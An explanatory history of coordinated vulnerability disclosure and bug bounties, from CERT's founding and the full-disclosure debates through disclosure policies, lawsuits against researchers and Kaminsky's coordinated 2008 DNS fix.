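# How coordinated vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties became cybersecurity norms before they became law

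## What happens when someone finds a security flaw

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to the maker of the affected product and agreeing with them on when to tell the public. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for such reports. Software companies, independent researchers and a few coordinating bodies developed both practices over about thirty years, through arguments, lawsuits and trial and error. For most of that time, no statute required either one. In 2020 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to publish a policy for receiving reports, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 places a similar duty on companies that supply software and connected devices in Europe.

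### The flaw and the people around it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security. Most bugs, such as a misspelt menu, are not vulnerabilities, but a flaw that lets strangers log in is. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability one number. They count a flaw as a vulnerability if it results in harm to a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability, or in a breach of its security policy, "explicit or implicit". Including implicit policies matters because few manufacturers write down that a router should refuse strangers. Under the same rules, an insecure factory setting normally counts as a vulnerability, and a brute-force flood of traffic normally does not.

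An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability, and a patch is a code change that removes the vulnerability. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the US policy institute RAND, uses "zero-day" for a vulnerability with no publicly released fix. The name originally referred to the number of days the vendor had known of the problem. Under RAND's definition, a flaw reported privately to the vendor is still a zero-day until a fix is publicly released, even if the vendor has known about it for two months.

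The vendor is whoever makes or maintains the product, including volunteers who maintain open-source code. The finder is the person or team that discovers the vulnerability. Sometimes a coordinator passes messages between them, settles disagreements and helps decide when to publish. The oldest coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. An embargo is an agreement among these parties to keep the flaw secret until a date or an event, usually the release of a fix.

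### From report to repair

In a hypothetical case, a researcher discovers on day 0 that a popular home router lets anyone on the internet log in by sending an overlong password. The researcher must first work out whom to tell. Vendors can post the address for reports on their websites in a small file called security.txt, which has a standard format that both people and programs can read. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warned US agencies that without a clear contact, finders search for staff on social media or give up. A finder who gets no answer can turn to a coordinator.

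A usable report gives the location of the flaw, its likely impact and the steps to reproduce it, often with a proof of concept, a small harmless exploit that shows the flaw is real. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) advises vendors to reply within two or three business days and to keep reports out of the customer-support queue, where staff may overlook them or leak them by accident. CISA wrote the guide with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber-security bodies of Japan, the Netherlands and Britain.

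Someone then triages the report, checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious before anyone works on a fix. Some reports leave out the details needed to reproduce the problem, and others describe a flaw the vendor already knows about. Next, engineers write and test a patch. CISA and its partners want them to look for other flaws of the same class while working on the code, and to let the finder try the patch, since the finder is well placed to notice if it fails.

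Shared code makes all of this harder. If the router's login page comes from a library that forty other manufacturers also use, each of them needs time to prepare a patch, and the first to release one may reveal the flaw in the others' products. An embargo is also more likely to leak when more companies are part of it. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from an international forum of incident-response teams, covers such cases. It advises vendors to build contacts with their suppliers, and with the companies that use their code, before any flaw turns up. It treats a coordinator as optional, but particularly helpful when a flaw affects many vendors.

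On release day the vendor ships the patch and publishes an advisory, a notice that tells users which versions are affected and what to do. The advisory carries the flaw's CVE number, which the vendor or another authorised body can reserve in advance. The CVE catalogue began in 1999, and MITRE, a US non-profit, issued every number until 2016 (CVE Program, 2022). Vendors can now join as numbering authorities, with the first right to number flaws in their own products. They must file the public record for a number within 72 hours of publishing it. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for the finder, the vendor and any coordinator to publish on the same day.

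Some vendors skip the advisory and include the repair in a routine update, a practice called a "silent fix". Users then see no reason to hurry, and fewer install it.

Even with a good advisory, a router stays vulnerable until its owner updates it. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap. Attackers can take advantage of this gap because they can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

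### The finder's choices

The researcher with the router does not have to do any of this. Finders have other options, and each affects users, the vendor and attackers differently.

Someone who finds a security flaw may choose to tell no one. Some people keep quiet because they hope nobody malicious will find the same flaw, and others because a non-disclosure agreement binds them. The vendor cannot repair a flaw it does not know about, and users remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. CERT/CC points out in *Disclosure Choices* that it is hard to establish how often silence leads to harm, because flaws kept secret do not appear in the data.

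Someone who finds a security flaw can sell it to a broker, a government or a criminal. If the buyer plans to use the flaw to break into systems, the purchase loses its value when the vendor ships a patch. Frei (2013), in *The Known Unknowns in Cyber Security*, argued that flaws known only to such closed groups are a present danger to everyone who runs the software. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells volunteer maintainers that there are incentives not to report flaws, "sometimes including cash".

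Someone who finds a security flaw can tell the vendor and no one else. The vendor may then write a fix and notify its customers privately. That can work for an industrial controller with two hundred known buyers. For a router sold in shops, or for open-source code that anyone can download, the vendor has no list of users to notify. The vendor also has nobody pressing it to finish the fix.

Someone who finds a flaw can publish everything at once, a practice known as full disclosure. Users learn of the flaw immediately and can unplug the product or complain, and other researchers can confirm the finding. Attackers learn of it too, often with a working proof of concept. FIRST's list of reasons for publishing before a fix exists includes fame and profit, but also vendors who never answer or who deny that the flaw is a flaw, fear of legal trouble, and evidence that someone is already exploiting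 it.

The finder can also report the flaw privately and publish later, which is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). CERT/CC regards this as the best balance between the public's right to know and the danger of telling attackers first. But CERT/CC has been inconsistent about how the publication date is set. In one version of its explanation, it treats a date the finder proposes and a date the finder and vendor negotiate as the same thing. In another, it separates them and concedes that failed negotiations may end in full disclosure. Some vendors take "coordinated" to mean that they choose the date.

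### One flaw under three policies

In the router example, the researcher finds the flaw on day 0. On day 40 an attacker independently finds it and tells nobody. The vendor has a fix ready on day 60. Suppose also that a typical owner installs the update 15 days after its release, and that the release alerts every attacker to the flaw. The table shows the number of days on which somebody could break into that owner's router.

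| Policy | Only the day-40 attacker can strike | Any attacker can strike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure on day 0 | none | days 0–75 (75) | 75 |
| Vendor picks the date, releases on day 60 | days 40–60 (20) | days 60–75 (15) | 35 |
| Vendor picks the date, waits until day 180 | days 40–180 (140) | days 180–195 (15) | 155 |
| 90-day deadline, vendor releases on day 60 | days 40–60 (20) | days 60–75 (15) | 35 |
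| 90-day deadline, vendor waits until day 90 | days 40–90 (50) | days 90–105 (15) | 65 |
| 45-day deadline, fix on day 60 | days 40–45 (5) | days 45–75 (30) | 35 |

A disclosure deadline is a fixed number of days after which the finder publishes the flaw, whether or not a fix exists. The 90-day deadline later became the best known. A deadline makes no difference when the vendor is prompt, as the two identical rows show, but with a slow vendor it cuts the worst case from 155 days to 65. A deadline can also be too short. At 45 days, the finder publishes two weeks before the fix, and any attacker can use the flaw in the meantime.

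Counting days is too crude a measure because it treats one quiet attacker and a crowd as equally bad. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who took part in the early disclosure debates, offered a better one. Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*, called the period until users have installed the patch the "window of exposure", and in Crypto-Gram (2001) Schneier described it as the area under a graph of danger against time. On this view, advocates of secrecy and of full disclosure both want the smallest possible area but disagree about how to get it.

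As a rough estimate, if one attacker can exploit the flaw before it is public and 100 can afterward, full disclosure results in 100 × 75 = 7,500 attacker-days. The total is 20 + 1,500 = 1,520 for the prompt vendor and 1,640 for the vendor that waits until day 180, which is hardly worse. The apparently strong case for leaving vendors alone depends on giving the quiet attacker the same weight as each of the others. If that attacker is a criminal group able to hit every router in the country and deserves a weight of 50, the slow vendor's total rises to 8,500, worse than publishing on day 0.

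The figures are also biased against full disclosure because they assume that publicity doesn't change how fast the vendor works. If an outcry got the router repaired within about 15 days, the total would match that of the quiet report. Owners who read the news on day 0 could also switch off remote login that evening, whereas under an embargo they wouldn't know they needed to. Much of the argument over disclosure is about two unknowns, how fast vendors move under pressure and who else already knows about the flaw.

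There is some evidence on the second. CERT/CC has collected several estimates of rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same vulnerability. Finifter and colleagues found that more than one party had discovered 15 of 668 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser, or 2.25%. In the RAND study, Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days within a year. Herr and Schneier put the yearly rate at 11% to 20% for browsers and 22% for Android. If discoveries came at an even pace, these yearly rates would mean a chance of roughly 0.6% to 2.7% that someone else finds the router flaw by day 40, so the invented researcher is unlucky. But the estimates mostly count people who reported what they found, and attackers have strong reasons not to report. They also date from 2017 or earlier.

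A second report of a flaw can end an embargo early even when no attacker is involved. In 2014 Google and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, at around the same time. After the second report, the OpenSSL team suspected a leak and published quickly, before some of those affected could prepare fixes. CERT/CC considers this a failure of coordination and advises people to judge each duplicate report on its own facts, partly because researchers talk to each other and look for flaws in the same places.

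### Disclosure policies, bounties and norms

Organisations that want reports of security flaws can publish a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP), which explains how to report flaws and how they will treat people who do. CISA's 2020 directive sets out what US agencies' policies must include: which systems people may test and how, where to send a report, when to expect a reply, and a commitment, known as a safe harbour, not to pursue legal action against anyone who makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Agencies must accept anonymous reports and may not restrict testing to US citizens or people they have vetted. They may ask a finder to stay silent only for a reasonable, limited time. A VDP does not promise payment, and CISA suggested that agencies say so.

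In a bug bounty, the organisation also pays for valid reports of specified kinds of flaw. The money attracts people who would not otherwise have looked, but it also brings more bad reports, so many organisations hire an outside platform to sort them. Some bounties are open only to invited researchers. Payment can also distort behaviour. CERT/CC has seen finders share a flaw with friends before reporting it so that several people could claim part of the reward. A bounty's terms can also include a non-disclosure agreement that stops finders from discussing the flaw publicly, so CISA and its partners tell vendors to read a platform's terms before signing up.

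Most of this developed as a norm, a practice that people in a field expect of one another and enforce through reputation and publicity before any law requires it. CISA describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as a set of norms and standards that the field developed collectively, and complains that some companies still meet an unsolicited report with fear. The norm has force because vendors are exposed to publicity. Anyone who knows of a flaw can publish it at any time without notice, and CISA told agencies to plan on that basis. If a vendor will not assign a CVE number to a publicly known flaw in its own product, it loses the first claim to do so after 72 hours, and the CVE Program can have someone else write the entry. Finders face milder penalties. FIRST advises a vendor whose finder has gone public early to get in touch, "express disappointment" and stay positive.

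## Secret lists, CERT and full disclosure, 1988 to 2002

In 1988 there was no agreed way to report a security flaw. People who found one usually told the vendor quietly or shared it with friends. The first institution for handling flaws was created in response to an emergency. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a new graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. According to Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, it infected several thousand computers by guessing weak passwords and exploiting vulnerabilities that some people already knew about. Morris became the first person convicted under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and received three years' probation and a fine.

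DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, expected more attacks as the network grew. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) recounts that William Scherlis wrote a memo to the agency's head proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research, Craig Fields, ran into Larry Druffel, who led Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and they agreed to set up a response team in Pittsburgh. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, now CERT/CC, on 6 December. Its job was to respond to threats, coordinate research, get vulnerabilities repaired and make users more aware of security.

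Scherlis later told Communications of the ACM that CERT's founders wanted a safe place where institutions could share information they might not want to make public. The founders also expected other teams to follow, and in 1990 those teams formed FIRST, an international forum. Confidentiality made sense for victims reporting break-ins, but it suited vulnerabilities less well because the people at risk were usually not told about them.

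### Zardoz, CERT's silence and Bugtraq

Outside CERT, some security specialists were already sharing flaws on a closed mailing list called Zardoz, formally Security Digest. It began in 1989, and its last recorded issue dates from 1991. Cautious members only hinted at new bugs. In the argument that followed, according to Duo Security, some members thought the list was useless unless posts explained exactly how to exploit a hole, while others feared that those explanations would reach attackers. Both had a point, because an administrator could not check a machine with only a hint, and one leaked copy of a detailed post would give an outsider working instructions for an attack.

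CERT faced the same problem and chose caution. As Schneier described the system in 2001, CERT verified each report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix existed. A vendor could therefore avoid publication by never writing a fix. Schneier wrote that some vendors threatened or smeared researchers who wanted to go public, and that many flaws stayed open for years, but he was arguing for full disclosure and gave no count of these cases. Official notices from the period do show how little users learned. flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure* cites a January 1990 notice that left out the details of a problem in a Texas Instruments industrial control system.

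CERT had defenders among researchers too. In December 1994 someone who had reported a flaw in software from SCO, a Unix vendor, refused to post the details publicly. SCO had released its fixes, but the writer argued that other vendors' code might still contain the same flaw and that administrators "in far off corners of the world" needed time to hear about it. The writer also suspected that some of the people demanding details might be attackers posing as researchers. This reasoning is still the standard case for an embargo when many products share code.

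Scott Chasin opened the Bugtraq mailing list on 5 November 1993, with a welcome message that described its purpose as recognising and preventing the use of security holes, not breaking into systems. According to Synack's *From subversives to CEOs*, the list had no moderator at first, so anyone who found a flaw could publish it without waiting for an intermediary such as CERT. Bugtraq also weakened the private trade in flaws, since anybody could now post one. Shepherd (2003), in *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?*, pointed out that would-be attackers read the same posts as administrators, and that the posts often included working code. Press coverage of serious flaws also gave researchers and security firms a reason to publish more.

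Software could also push vendors to act. In 1993 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published a paper on securing a site by breaking into it and announced a free scanner, later known as SATAN, that would look for known weaknesses. Hewlett-Packard issued a notice about the scanner before its release. A vendor can dispute one researcher's report much more easily than a test that any customer can run.

### The case for full disclosure

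Supporters of full disclosure believed that vendors repair flaws only under pressure. Schneier argued that software companies had no market incentive to take security seriously and no liability for neglecting it, so bad publicity was the only pressure on them. Publishing details added to that pressure because vendors could deny a vague report. They could still call a precise one "theoretical", and Schneier accused Microsoft of doing both until someone produced working code.

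Critics of full disclosure replied that pressure could produce bad fixes. Mary Ann Davidson, Oracle's chief security officer, said that a good patch took more than three days' work. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, warned that if openness about flaws always led to attacks, vendors would find "other ways to protect their customers". Schneier thought this sounded like a threat to go back to secrecy. Scott Blake of the security firm BindView, which was working with Microsoft on disclosure rules, partly agreed with the vendors' critics. He said in 2003 that "the stick of full disclosure has worked" and that researchers should now ease off.

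A second belief was that attackers often know about a flaw before the public does, so secrecy mainly keeps defenders ignorant. Shepherd gives the example of a flaw in the Apache web server that the security firm Internet Security Systems (ISS) reported in 2002. Attackers had been exploiting it for more than four months before the public learned of it.

Marcus Ranum, a security researcher, attacked this reasoning in "Script Kiddiez Suck", a talk at the Black Hat security conference in 2000. Script kiddies are unskilled attackers who run tools written by others. Ranum urged professionals to keep vulnerabilities secret and stop writing tools that exploit them. He called hacking "amateur terrorism" and wanted fewer nuisance attackers so that the industry could see the serious ones. Even if an expert attacker already knows of a vulnerability, that can be a poor reason to equip thousands of novices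 to exploit it. Schneier accepted that the danger rises "by orders of magnitude" once someone writes an automatic tool. Later estimates of how often vulnerabilities are independently rediscovered were fairly low, which gives Ranum some support, although in the Apache case attackers knew of the vulnerability before the public did.

The last premise was that defenders need the details. An administrator who has them can write a rule that detects an attack, shut down the affected service, or check whether a patch works. Culp answered that administrators can apply a patch or change a setting without knowing how to carry out the attack, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

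The aspirin comparison assumes that the patch works. Shepherd notes that Sun Microsystems had to recall flawed patches for its Solaris system in 2002, and that administrators can use exploit code to test whether a patch has closed the hole. Culp accepted diagnostic tools if only legitimate administrators could use them, and otherwise thought it better not to build them. Schneier agreed that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and "possibly criminal", but defended demonstration code as research. In practice, legitimate tools are hard to distinguish from harmful ones. Critics vilified Farmer for writing SATAN, but within a few years security companies were selling similar scanners to administrators.

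### Code Red and Slammer

Culp's essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, published in October 2001, opened with five recent worms: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Code Red attacked computers running Microsoft's web server software. Duo Security reports that it infected 359,104 machines in less than 14 hours, while *Software Vulnerabilities* (Cencini, Yu and Chan, 2005) gives a lower figure of 265,000 in the first 24 hours. Either number was far more than a security team could handle by hand.

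Culp pointed out that all five worms exploited flaws for which someone had already published step-by-step instructions. They used the published techniques, and in some cases the same file names and identical code. This is good evidence that the worm writers copied, but it doesn't show that they would have failed without the published code. Culp claimed only that withholding it would "raise the bar".

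Culp also pointed out that vendors had released patches well before the worms, in some cases a year earlier. If publishing exploits was supposed to frighten users into protecting themselves, it had failed. But the existence of the patches supports what advocates of full disclosure argued about vendors. The failures were in installing the patches and configuring the machines. Christey and Wysopal (2002), in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, attributed much of the success of Code Red and Nimda to network services that customers did not need and had left running.

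*Security Experts Tighten Grip on Flaws Process* (Fisher, 2003) reported that Gerhard Eschelbeck of the security company Qualys had found that the number of systems open to a critical flaw halved every 30 days, and that 80% of exploits were available within 60 days of disclosure. At those rates, a quarter of the vulnerable machines would still be open when most of the exploits had arrived. If the halving continued for a year, fewer than one in 4,000 would remain. Worms that exploited year-old flaws must therefore have spread largely through machines that nobody was maintaining, and Eschelbeck did find that some flaws had a virtually unlimited life span. A longer embargo or more alarming publicity would have done little to protect those machines.

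Large companies and security vendors liked Culp's essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), whose title is itself critical of Microsoft. Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier replied that there really was a fire.

In 2002 David Litchfield of the security firm NGSSoftware presented a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database at Black Hat and demonstrated sample code that exploited it. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm infected about 75,000 victims within minutes and slowed traffic across the internet. Litchfield realised that the worm's author might have used the sample code as a template. He began to question the benefit of publishing such code, saying that in some cases the bad might outweigh the good.

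This carries more weight than Culp's complaint, because Litchfield had published the code and had no product to protect. Still, nobody can say how long the worm's author would have taken without the code. Both worms are better evidence against releasing working code than against telling people that a flaw exists, which Culp did not oppose. In his description of good practice, the finder worked with the vendor until a patch was ready, then published which products were affected, how much damage an attacker could do and what users should do about it.

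### Putting the rules in writing

During this argument, several people were writing rules that drew on both sides. They also needed a shared way to refer to flaws, and MITRE created the CVE list for this purpose in 1999. Its designers wanted anyone to be free to share it, unlike the closed lists of ten years earlier.

In July 1999 Russ Cooper, who ran NTBugtraq, a mailing list about Windows flaws, published one of the earliest disclosure policies. He reproduced each reported flaw, then gave the vendor 48 hours, not counting weekends, to confirm it and at most 14 days to fix it. The finder could insist on publication at any time.

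Vendors kept complaining that "we were never given a chance", or appealing to an unwritten rule about advance notice. In response, a researcher using the name rain forest puppy put a notice period in writing in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, announced on Bugtraq in June 2000. The researcher promised to follow the policy but did not mean to push it on anyone. After more than 400 suggestions, rain forest puppy (2000) summed up the revision in *RFPolicy v2.0* as "Less stringent on timeframes, more stringent on communication."

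Rain forest puppy's *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000) gave a vendor five working days, counted on the finder's calendar, to reply to a report. After that, the vendor owed the finder an update at least every five working days. If the vendor went silent, the finder could publish. A vendor that kept in touch was supposed to get whatever time it needed to fix the flaw, "within fair reason", although people often mistake the five days for a deadline to fix it. The policy reminded vendors that wanted more than five days to reply that, strictly speaking, finders owed them nothing. In return for waiting, finders could expect credit and perhaps a software licence. The policy discouraged payment because it could look like extortion, and few companies paid for flaws at the time.

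From 9 October 2000, eight days before the revised RFPolicy came out, CERT/CC's policy was to publish every vulnerability 45 days after it was reported, whether or not a fix existed (CERT/CC 2000). It might publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair meant changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. Vendors could negotiate the schedule. CERT/CC justified the change with the full-disclosure movement's own argument that, without responsible publication, finders often felt they had "no choice" but to go public to force vendors to act. It still refused to distribute exploits, which it said helped few people and harmed many. It also rejected shorter periods because it said 45 days was already a tough deadline for a large organisation. Schneier still complained that paying subscribers got the information immediately.

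In February 2002 Steve Christey of MITRE and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake tried to turn these private policies into a common standard. They submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes the internet's technical standards. Christey (2002) said in *it's all about timing* that much of the draft was based on RFPolicy, with matching duties added for vendors. By "responsible" disclosure, Christey and Wysopal meant a formal, repeatable process, though the word later drew objections.

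Under the IETF document, a vendor had to acknowledge a report within seven days and should send updates every seven days. It should also try to resolve the flaw within 30 days, and had to give specific reasons if it could not. Finders should check that the flaw was real, give the vendor everything needed to reproduce it, and allow more time to a vendor acting in good faith. For the stages from discovery to release, the document applied the obligatory "MUST" to vendors, coordinators and customers, but only "SHOULD" and "MAY" to finders. This was realistic, since an IETF document could hardly bind an anonymous volunteer.

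The Organization for Internet Safety (OIS) came from the vendors' side, and its members included Microsoft, Oracle, Symantec and @stake. Its founders met at a Microsoft forum in autumn 2001, a few weeks after Culp's essay, and the group released its first guidelines in July 2003. According to *OIS Tackles Vulnerability Reporting* (Fisher, 2003), the plan was to stay close to the draft Christey and Wysopal had sent to the IETF. The table compares the main terms, and its OIS row follows Cencini and colleagues' summary of the second version (2004).

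| Rules | Vendor's first reply | Vendor's updates | When the flaw becomes public | Details and exploit code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy v2.0, 2000 | 5 working days | every 5 working days | after silence, or when the finder decides; a joint release preferred | everything at once |
| CERT/CC, 2000 | no set time | no set time | 45 days after the report, with exceptions | no exploits |
| Christey and Wysopal, 2002 | 7 days | every 7 days | on an agreed date, or through a coordinator if the vendor overruns | vendor may ask for up to 30 days' delay |
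| OIS, 2004 | 7 days, plus 3 after a reminder | every 7 days | after a remedy exists | only defenders and similar groups for 30 days |

In the earlier example, the router's maker has a fix on day 60. A finder following RFPolicy will probably wait if the maker writes every week. CERT/CC will publish on day 45 unless the maker negotiates an extension. Under the 2002 draft, the maker must explain the delay on day 30, should then get more time from the finder, and can ask for the details to stay secret until day 90. Under the OIS guidelines, the maker issues a short advisory on day 60, and only defenders and similar groups receive exploit details before day 90.

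If a vendor ignores the report, RFPolicy lets the finder publish after about a week, while the OIS guidelines have the finder send a reminder and then, after ten days of silence, turn to a coordinator or an arbitrator. Independent researchers saw this as the guidelines' weak point, and at Black Hat in 2003 they criticised OIS for including no way to hold vendors to account for breaking the rules. Members replied that the guidelines were voluntary and that they had no way to police vendors, so public opinion would have to judge. Culp, now speaking for OIS, said the guidelines put more pressure on Microsoft because they gave finders options if it stalled. Thor Larholm of the consultancy PivX Solutions called them a political tool for blaming researchers who declined to follow them.

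Cencini and colleagues note that OIS had not invited researchers or end users to join. Dave Aitel, a former @stake consultant who ran a security company, told Fisher (2004), in *OIS Fights Internet Danger*, that the group wanted to show Congress overwhelming support and get its rules made into law. Wysopal, who had joined OIS through @stake, answered that the document itself proposed self-regulation and no legislation. OIS had trouble persuading the people who found most of the flaws to accept its rules as their own, and its membership did not help.

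### Why the internet draft never became a standard

Christey and Wysopal withdrew their draft from the IETF within months, and the IETF's records mark it as expired in October 2002. The immediate problem was the draft's scope. In a message to the IETF's mailing list that December, Christey (2002) explained that many people in the IETF's security group doubted whether it should adopt "human practices" when its business was technical protocols. Valdis Kletnieks, a systems engineer at Virginia Tech, also wrote on the list that he thought the general view was that the draft was very good and reasonable, but that the IETF didn't write standards on its subject (Kletnieks, 2002).

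Christey's account suggests that a friendlier venue would not have made agreement easy. Ten early reviewers had sent 600 comments. Even the basic rule, 30 days' notice to the vendor unless the parties agreed otherwise, was disputed. Some researchers and administrators wanted less notice, and some vendors wanted more. The drafters considered FIRST as a venue, but valued the IETF's international reach and open comment process. They knew of no equivalent body for human practices, and OIS did not offer open discussion.

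The US government was also a doubtful sponsor for the draft. Richard Clarke, the White House's cyber-security adviser, had shown interest, but Christey worried that Clarke's staff were not allowing for the many finders who were amateurs or lived outside the United States. A US rule would have had little influence on them. Christey and Wysopal instead planned to revise the draft and look for influential people and companies willing to adopt it.

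The practice spread anyway, largely because nobody needed permission to follow it. Anyone could copy or change RFPolicy, which included a paragraph for finders to paste into their first email, stating which policy applied and that the vendor had about five days to respond. A single researcher could set a deadline for a company that had never agreed to one, and the threat of publication was credible because the researcher could always post to Bugtraq. CERT/CC could also apply its 45-day deadline on its own, since it already had the reports.

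Companies that found flaws in other companies' products also had reasons to commit to rules. After critics attacked its handling of the Apache flaw and two others in 2002, ISS published a policy setting out the steps it would take. Like CERT/CC, ISS gave paying customers early notice, and would tell them about a flaw one day after it told the vendor. Shepherd asked what would stop an attacker from subscribing.

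By January 2004 a US presidential advisory body, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, was recommending much the same practice: vendors should acknowledge a report within seven business days, a coordinator should step in if the finder could not reach the vendor, and finders should withhold exploit code. It also asked vendors not to threaten people who reported flaws. The recommendations were not binding, but the time limits still settled into a range. CERT/CC's current guidance, *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, describes acknowledgement within 24 to 48 hours as common and 45 to 90 days as the normal period before publication.

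## Lawsuits and the move to "coordinated" disclosure, 2001 to 2010

RFPolicy and CERT/CC's disclosure timetable were voluntary, and following them did not protect a finder from legal action by the vendor. Between 2001 and 2010, companies and prosecutors used copyright, trade secret and computer crime laws against people who exposed weaknesses in products.

### Four cases

On 16 July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a 27-year-old Russian programmer, as he was leaving Las Vegas. He had just spoken at DEF CON, a hacker conference, about weaknesses in Adobe's electronic books. Prosecutors charged him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which bans trafficking in tools that bypass copy protection. Sklyarov had written part of a program that stripped the protection from Adobe's files, and his employer, ElcomSoft, had sold it online. According to the Electronic Frontier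 Foundation (EFF, 2002), a US digital-rights group, the charge concerned the program and not the talk. But he was within US jurisdiction only because he had come to give the talk.

Sklyarov spent three weeks in custody and faced up to 25 years in prison. Adobe, which had alerted the FBI to the program, withdrew its support for the complaint within days, but only the government could end the case. In December 2001 the U.S. Attorney's Office agreed to defer the charges, and later dismiss them, if he testified in the case against ElcomSoft. A year later a jury acquitted the company on all counts, as EFF's *Jury Acquits Elcomsoft in eBook Copyright Case* (2002) reported. The verdict did little to clarify the law. The foreman told reporters that the jurors had found the DMCA confusing, which helped convince them that Russian executives might not fully understand it either, according to Out-Law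 News. Music-industry groups had also invoked the DMCA against researchers who had no product to sell, warning Ed Felten, a professor, and his team that they could face action under it for presenting a paper on weaknesses in copy protection for digital music.

In 2005, Michael Lynn quit his job at ISS shortly before showing an audience at the Black Hat conference how attackers could run their own code on Cisco's routers. According to Duo Security, Cisco had his slides cut out of the conference materials, seized CDs of the research, and took legal action against Lynn and Black Hat for disclosing its trade secrets. Lynn settled and agreed not to present the material again. Schneier objected that a company that can suppress news of its flaws has no incentive to fix them.

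In 2008 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned to explain at DEF CON how to rewrite the magnetic stripe on a Boston subway ticket so that it held more than $600. The transit authority sued them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the same law prosecutors had used against Robert Morris, and obtained a restraining order that stopped the talk. The students had met the authority's staff beforehand and did not intend to publish everything they knew. The authority attached their slides and vulnerability report to its complaint, and both ended up online. A judge lifted the order after the conference. Some researchers thought two weeks' notice was too short, since a month was the usual minimum even for software. Others answered that the authority could have asked for more time.

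Andrew Auernheimer is a less sympathetic example. In 2010 he and Daniel Spitler found that AT&T's website would give anyone the email addresses of iPad owners. They wrote a script that collected 120,000 of them, including those of many government officials, and took the story to the press. Federal prosecutors charged both men under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Spitler pleaded guilty, while Auernheimer went to trial and was sentenced to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court overturned Auernheimer's conviction because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong place, and it did not decide whether collecting the addresses was a crime. A few addresses would have proved the flaw, so the case is a better example of prosecution for harvesting data than for reporting a problem.

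Neither Sklyarov nor Auernheimer ended up with a conviction. Researchers deciding whether to report a flaw to a vendor still had reason to worry, because any vindication came months or years after the arrest or court order. Most laws and policies protecting good-faith research arrived after 2010.

### Kaminsky and the DNS flaw

The court file in the subway case, *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al* (2008), includes a news column praising another researcher, Dan Kaminsky, for the "responsible nature of his disclosure". Kaminsky had spent that spring organising the largest secret repair the internet industry had attempted.

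His flaw was in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as google.com into numerical addresses. An internet provider's name server looks up an address and stores it for a while. Attackers who get the server to store a false address can send the provider's customers to a fake site. Their forged reply must reach the server before the real one and carry the right identification number, one of 65,536. If the real reply arrived first, attackers used to have to wait until the stored address expired, which could take days.

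Kaminsky found that an attacker can race again immediately by asking the server for names that do not exist, such as 1.google.com and then 2.google.com. The server has no stored answer for any of them, so each request gives the attacker another chance. One successful forgery can redirect google.com itself. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) reported that his test attacks took as little as ten seconds.

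The flaw was in the design of DNS, so nearly every vendor's software had it. Kaminsky contacted Paul Vixie, whose non-profit distributed the most widely used DNS software. Vixie told him never to repeat the explanation over a mobile phone. On 31 March 2008 sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters, including engineers from Cisco and Microsoft and developers of the main DNS programs. *Secret Geek A-Team Hacks Back, Defends Worldwide Web* (Davis, 2008) describes a Dutch programmer who flew in from Amsterdam without knowing why. Kaminsky told the group that he would present the flaw at Black Hat on 6 August, so they had to work to his deadline.

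They chose a fix that would reveal as little as possible. Each request would leave from a randomly chosen port, a second number that a reply has to match. A forger would have to guess both numbers, which cut the odds of a correct guess from one in 65,536 to about one in four billion. Another programmer, Dan Bernstein, had recommended random ports years earlier for other reasons, so the change did not directly reveal the new attack. The fix was only a stopgap. Davis reports that a week of nonstop guessing over a fast connection would probably still succeed, although network operators could notice the traffic and block it.

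The vendors kept the secret for 99 days. On 8 July Microsoft, Cisco, Sun, Red Hat and others released their patches together. Sophos' *Dan Kaminsky Strikes Again With DNS Vulnerability* noted that vendors had attempted a joint release before, for a network-management protocol, but had never really succeeded on this scale. Some large internet providers, including Comcast, had received patches early, according to ADTmag's *Massive Patch Coming for DNS Vulnerability* (2008).

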